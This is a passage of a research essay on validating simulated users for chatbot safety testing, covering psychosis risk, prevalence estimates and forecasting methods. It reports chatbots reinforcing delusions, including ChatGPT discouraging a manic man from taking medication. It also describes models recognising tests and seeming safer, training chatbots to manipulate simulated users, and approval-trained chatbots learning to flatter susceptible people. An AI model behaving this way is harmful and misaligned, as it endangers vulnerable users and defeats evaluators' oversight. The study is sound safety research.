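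Two more analyses would make the result more useful. For the changed-chatbot test, the researchers could fit the translation from task to conversation only on people who received impartial feedback, then predict the agreeable group. They could also fit an evidence weight to each person's first four ratings and predict the last four. If these predictions were accurate and those based on the advice task were not, the equation would be sound, but its parameters would have to be fitted to conversations.

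A pilot with about 40 people should come first, because nearly everyone might drop their first guess at once under impartial feedback, which would leave hardly any differences between people to predict.

### Harmless beliefs and honest instructions

A wrong guess about odd numbers is harmless to most people, but it may not be to someone who already finds secret messages in numbers. Clinicians should ask participants about this before the test, and the researchers should have a version of the test about something else, such as invented plants.

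Lying to people who suspect that others deceive them could confirm their suspicion. Hauke and colleagues avoided this by giving honest instructions. The proposed study could do the same by warning participants that the chatbot may choose examples to serve an aim of its own. The warning might make participants more careful than ordinary users, but both groups would get the same one.

Afterwards, a researcher would reveal the rule, show how the chatbot had picked its sequences, and ask participants to rate their first guess again. Anyone still convinced of that guess would get a longer explanation. A clinician who knows the participant should approve their participation and phone them the next day and a week later. An independent clinician should have the power to stop the study.

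People who have experienced psychosis, or a delusional spiral with a chatbot, should help design the study as paid members of the team. They may notice that an instruction about a hidden rule sounds like a trap, or that lost sleep would be a better sign of harm than a confidence rating.

Asking people about a belief may change it. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable, which would make them look harder to persuade than they are. To measure this effect, 100 additional participants without symptoms could receive agreeable feedback and rate their guess only at the start and the end. Comparing them with similar participants who rated every round would have about an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference.

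Donated chat logs could complement the experiment, because they contain the serious beliefs that researchers must not induce. A tester could fit a model to the first half of a person's log and use it to predict the second. But logs describe relatives and coworkers who never agreed to take part, so donors should be able to delete passages before handing a log over. Researchers should also share labels instead of text where possible, as Mehta and colleagues plan to do.

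### People who cannot take part

The people testers worry about most can take part in some tests. Some of the patients who completed Hauke and colleagues' advice task came from inpatient care, and six had a diagnosis of delusional disorder. But researchers must not have a sycophantic chatbot reinforce a patient's actual delusion.

With clinical supervision, researchers could study what happens when a chatbot gently questions a patient's belief. This might help the patient, and it would show how people with delusions respond to correction, which is hard to learn from the existing logs and card games. Patients who already use chatbots could also report their beliefs every week, as long as a clinician reads the reports and steps in when someone gets worse.

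Studies would still miss some people, including those too ill to consent and those too suspicious to join. Simulated users that represent them will have to be extrapolated from milder cases, and there is little reason to expect a smooth scale from mild to severe. In Hauke and colleagues' study, the patients' model fit some members of the high-risk group and the controls' model fit others, so an average high-risk user would poorly represent many members of that group, let alone patients.

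A simulated user validated against one group of people may not match another group, even when neither group is ill. In Seshadri and colleagues' shop tasks, success rates with simulated and real users differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The proposed study could test one such step directly by fitting the model to participants with no symptoms or mild ones, then using it to predict the responses of those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. If the errors were no larger for the diagnosed group, testers could reasonably use the model for similar patients, but not for people more severely ill than anyone in the study. Until then, tests based on milder symptoms can show that a chatbot needs fixing, for example because it makes people certain of something false, but a chatbot that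 passes them could still be dangerous to someone with a fixed delusion.

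## From simulated harm to an estimate of risk

A chatbot that harms 12% of the simulated users in a test does not necessarily harm 12% of its real users, or anything close to it. The tester decided how many simulated users of each kind to include. To estimate the risk in a population, the tester also has to know how common each kind of user is:

total risk = the sum, over all kinds of user, of (share of users × chance that the chatbot harms a user of that kind)

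Even a perfectly realistic simulated user gives only the chance of harm to that kind of user. The table uses invented harm rates for two kinds of user and two chatbots to show how much the share of each kind of user can affect the estimate of risk.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, ordinary users | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Chance of harm, vulnerable users | 20% | 5% |
| Total risk if 0.07% of users are vulnerable | 0.114% | 0.123% |
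| Total risk if 1% of users are vulnerable | 0.299% | 0.169% |
| Harm rate in a test with equal numbers of both | 10.05% | 2.56% |

Chatbot A has the lower total risk if fewer than about 0.13% of users are vulnerable, and chatbot B does above that. A test with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users would make B look four times as safe, whatever their real shares.

Real chatbots also differ in which users bring out their worst behaviour. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Grok-3 and Grok-4 behaved much like the other chatbots with users who had OCD, but far worse than the others with manic users. An overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight manic users get, and SIM-VAIL weights its five vulnerabilities equally.

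### The average user or the worst-off

If 0.07% of a million users are vulnerable, chatbot A harms about 1,140 people, of whom 140 are vulnerable. Chatbot B harms about 1,235, of whom 35 are vulnerable. Compared with B, A harms 200 fewer ordinary users but 105 additional vulnerable ones.

The formula counts every harm equally, but an ordinary user might come away with a silly business idea while a vulnerable user ends up in hospital. If harm to a vulnerable user counts as twice as bad, B is already the better choice when 0.07% of users are vulnerable. Someone who thinks a company should protect its worst-off users first would choose B whatever the share. Simulations can be used to estimate the harm from each choice, but not to decide how to weigh one person's harm against another's.

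### How many users are vulnerable

The 0.07% in the example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin (2026) convert this to 560,000 people in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*.

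The estimate comes from an automated system that flags conversations, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially. When a condition is rare, even a few false alarms can distort the estimate. If only 0.02% of users had such signs and the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of the others, the estimate would still be 0.07%. If the system raised no false alarms but missed half of the affected users, the true share would be 0.14%, and B would be the safer chatbot in the example.

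*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that nobody has independently verified OpenAI's figures. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Steven Adler, a former safety research lead at OpenAI, who makes the more general criticism that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

Even an exact figure would count only people who show symptoms in a particular week. It would leave out people who are prone to psychosis but currently well, and they may be the ones in whom a chatbot could trigger an episode.

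A broader definition gives a far larger share. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, and 28% passed a questionnaire's cut-off for elevated psychosis risk. Most of these people would not meet a clinician's criteria for high risk, let alone develop psychosis. The share and the chance of harm have to refer to the same group. A tester who instead multiplied this 28% by a 20% chance of harm taken from simulated patients would conclude that chatbots harm more than one young adult in twenty.

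The figures also have to refer to the same unit, whether people or conversations. In Buck and Maheux's survey, the elevated-risk group made up 28% of chatbot users but 47% of those who used chatbots several times a day. If each conversation carries some risk, the tester needs the group's share of conversations, not of people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, report figures per conversation from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, and fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. A language model made these ratings from single conversations, so they indicate potential rather than actual harm.

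### What medical records add

Clinical records cover people whom doctors have seen. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. In Denmark, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) did a similar search covering nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, 38 had notes suggesting some kind of harm, and 11 of these (0.02% of all patients) had worsened delusions.

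These are probably undercounts, since doctors can only record chatbot use if they ask about it or patients mention it. Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is hardly comparable with OpenAI's figures, though they write that the two converge. Theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of ChatGPT users in one week.

Of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but doctors may also ask more questions when a patient first arrives with psychosis. The 61% is also not the chance that a chatbot will harm a first-episode patient, because calculating that would require knowing how many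 first-episode patients use chatbots and come to no harm. Sixteen of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so most were not new to psychiatry.

Records can't easily show what the chatbot caused, either. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, because heavy chatbot use may result from the illness. The chance of harm in the formula should include only harm that would not have happened without the chatbot. A simulation can estimate this by also running the same user with an impartial chatbot and comparing the outcomes.

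A rough independent estimate of the total could help check any forecast. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a survey that asked 4,156 readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. If each reader knew about 150 people well enough to notice, the 77 reported cases imply a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 people a year. Only 6 of the 60 cases that could be classified involved full psychosis in someone with no known risk factor, which would be a rate of about 1 in 100,000 a year. The same method gave roughly the right frequency of identical twins and of people called Michael. Blog readers' friends are an unusual sample, but if a simulation predicted that a chatbot would make 1% of its users psychotic within a year, this survey would be a good reason to distrust the prediction.

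### Stress tests and forecasts

A stress test should use difficult simulated users to find failures, but forecasting how often failures happen requires realistic users in realistic proportions. OpenAI reported both kinds of result in the same announcement. In the stress test, GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, which OpenAI had chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. The 8% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 fails in ordinary use.

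In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a method at OpenAI for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. They took a representative sample of real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared these rates with those seen after release. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time. Forecasts based on prompts chosen because they had made earlier models produce such content were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

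The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, and its worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. It also covers only a single reply, so it can't capture a belief that grows over many turns. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the predictions, but Williams and colleagues were predicting the chatbot's misbehaviour, not its effect on users.

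For harm that builds up, a tester could combine the two approaches by having simulated users continue a representative sample of real conversations. Such a sample would contain too few vulnerable users to study. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling rare cases and correcting for it afterwards. If vulnerable users make up 0.07% of the population but half of the test, each of their conversations should get a weight of 0.0014, and each ordinary user's conversation a weight of about 2.

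This correction doesn't solve the problem of measuring small risks. In the example, about 75 conversations per chatbot would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 5% among vulnerable users. Detecting the difference between 0.1% and 0.12% among ordinary users would take about 430,000 conversations per chatbot, and when only 0.07% of users are vulnerable, that smaller difference determines which chatbot has the lower total. Even with enough conversations, the simulated ordinary users would have to be accurate to well within 20%, and no validation study so far has shown accuracy close to that.

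A test with no failures can be just as uninformative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a chatbot that passes all 520 prompts in a test. This result multiplies the odds that its true failure rate is 0.1%, rather than 0.05%, by only 0.77.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast has to cover the many ways people might express the same worry. Chatbots may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. A simulated user that seems artificial could therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is.

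### Training a better manipulator

A manipulator can also practise on a faithful model of a susceptible person. For example, a developer could have a chatbot try thousands of approaches on simulated users and reward the ones that change the users' beliefs most.

Cheng and colleagues, who developed Equation-to-Behavior, showed a mild version of this. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors persuading a simulated court. Models trained on courts with varied belief-updating rules achieved 2.5% to 12% more belief change than models trained only on Bayesian courts. They learned, for example, to anticipate counterarguments and to use weak evidence more carefully. The listeners were all language models, so the gain may not carry over to people. It would be more likely to if the models were trained on simulated users validated against people.

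How much danger such a tool would add depends on who has it. A company with millions of users can already test messages on them directly, so it would gain less from a simulation than a fraudster, who can't run such tests without losing money or attracting attention. Targeting individuals would be harder, because fitted parameters are too unreliable to reveal much about any one person.

Manipulation could also arise without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A chatbot trained to win approval from realistic simulated users could learn to flatter the most susceptible ones.

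The developers of simulated users could reduce these risks by publishing results and validation data but keeping the most realistic vulnerable users on a controlled server. Outside researchers could submit a chatbot and receive its scores, with a limit on the number of attempts so that they could not easily train on the responses. However, other scientists would find it harder to check a model they can't download. Weilnhammer and colleagues released SIM-VAIL's code and data openly, which seems reasonable for prompted personas that nobody has calibrated on patients. The case for restricting access gets stronger as simulated users become more accurate.

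### Diagnosis and gullibility

A "psychosis user" that believes whatever a chatbot tells it would misrepresent most people with psychosis. The 17 Vanderbilt patients who used chatbots for neutral purposes also had psychotic disorders. Eight of them had schizophrenia, compared with 7 of the 28 whose psychosis had worsened. The groups did not differ significantly in previous hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts, although real differences could go undetected in groups this small.

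Sorting users by diagnosis also misses people who are at risk. Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness. A tester using diagnosis alone would have classed him as an ordinary user a week before he became manic. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, accordingly propose that delusional thinking arises from a combination of the user's vulnerabilities, their pattern of use and the chatbot's behaviour.

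Warnings can still be justified. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the Danish study, urges people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots. But a group can have a higher risk even if most of its members come to no harm. In the example, 80% of vulnerable users come to no harm with chatbot A. Testers could avoid some of the stigma by naming simulated users after the behavior the equation produces, such as "slow to accept corrections", instead of after an illness.

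Stigma also matters for safeguards that treat some users differently. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to safer models, and Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest choosing between several models as a conversation develops. Suppose a company used chatbot A by default and switched to B whenever a detector flagged a user as vulnerable. If 0.07% of users were vulnerable, and the detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the total risk would fall to about 0.105%, lower than with either chatbot alone. But 94% of the flagged users would not be vulnerable. Quietly switching them to a more careful chatbot would do them little harm, whereas blocking their accounts or telling them that they seem psychotic could humiliate them and drive away people who need help.
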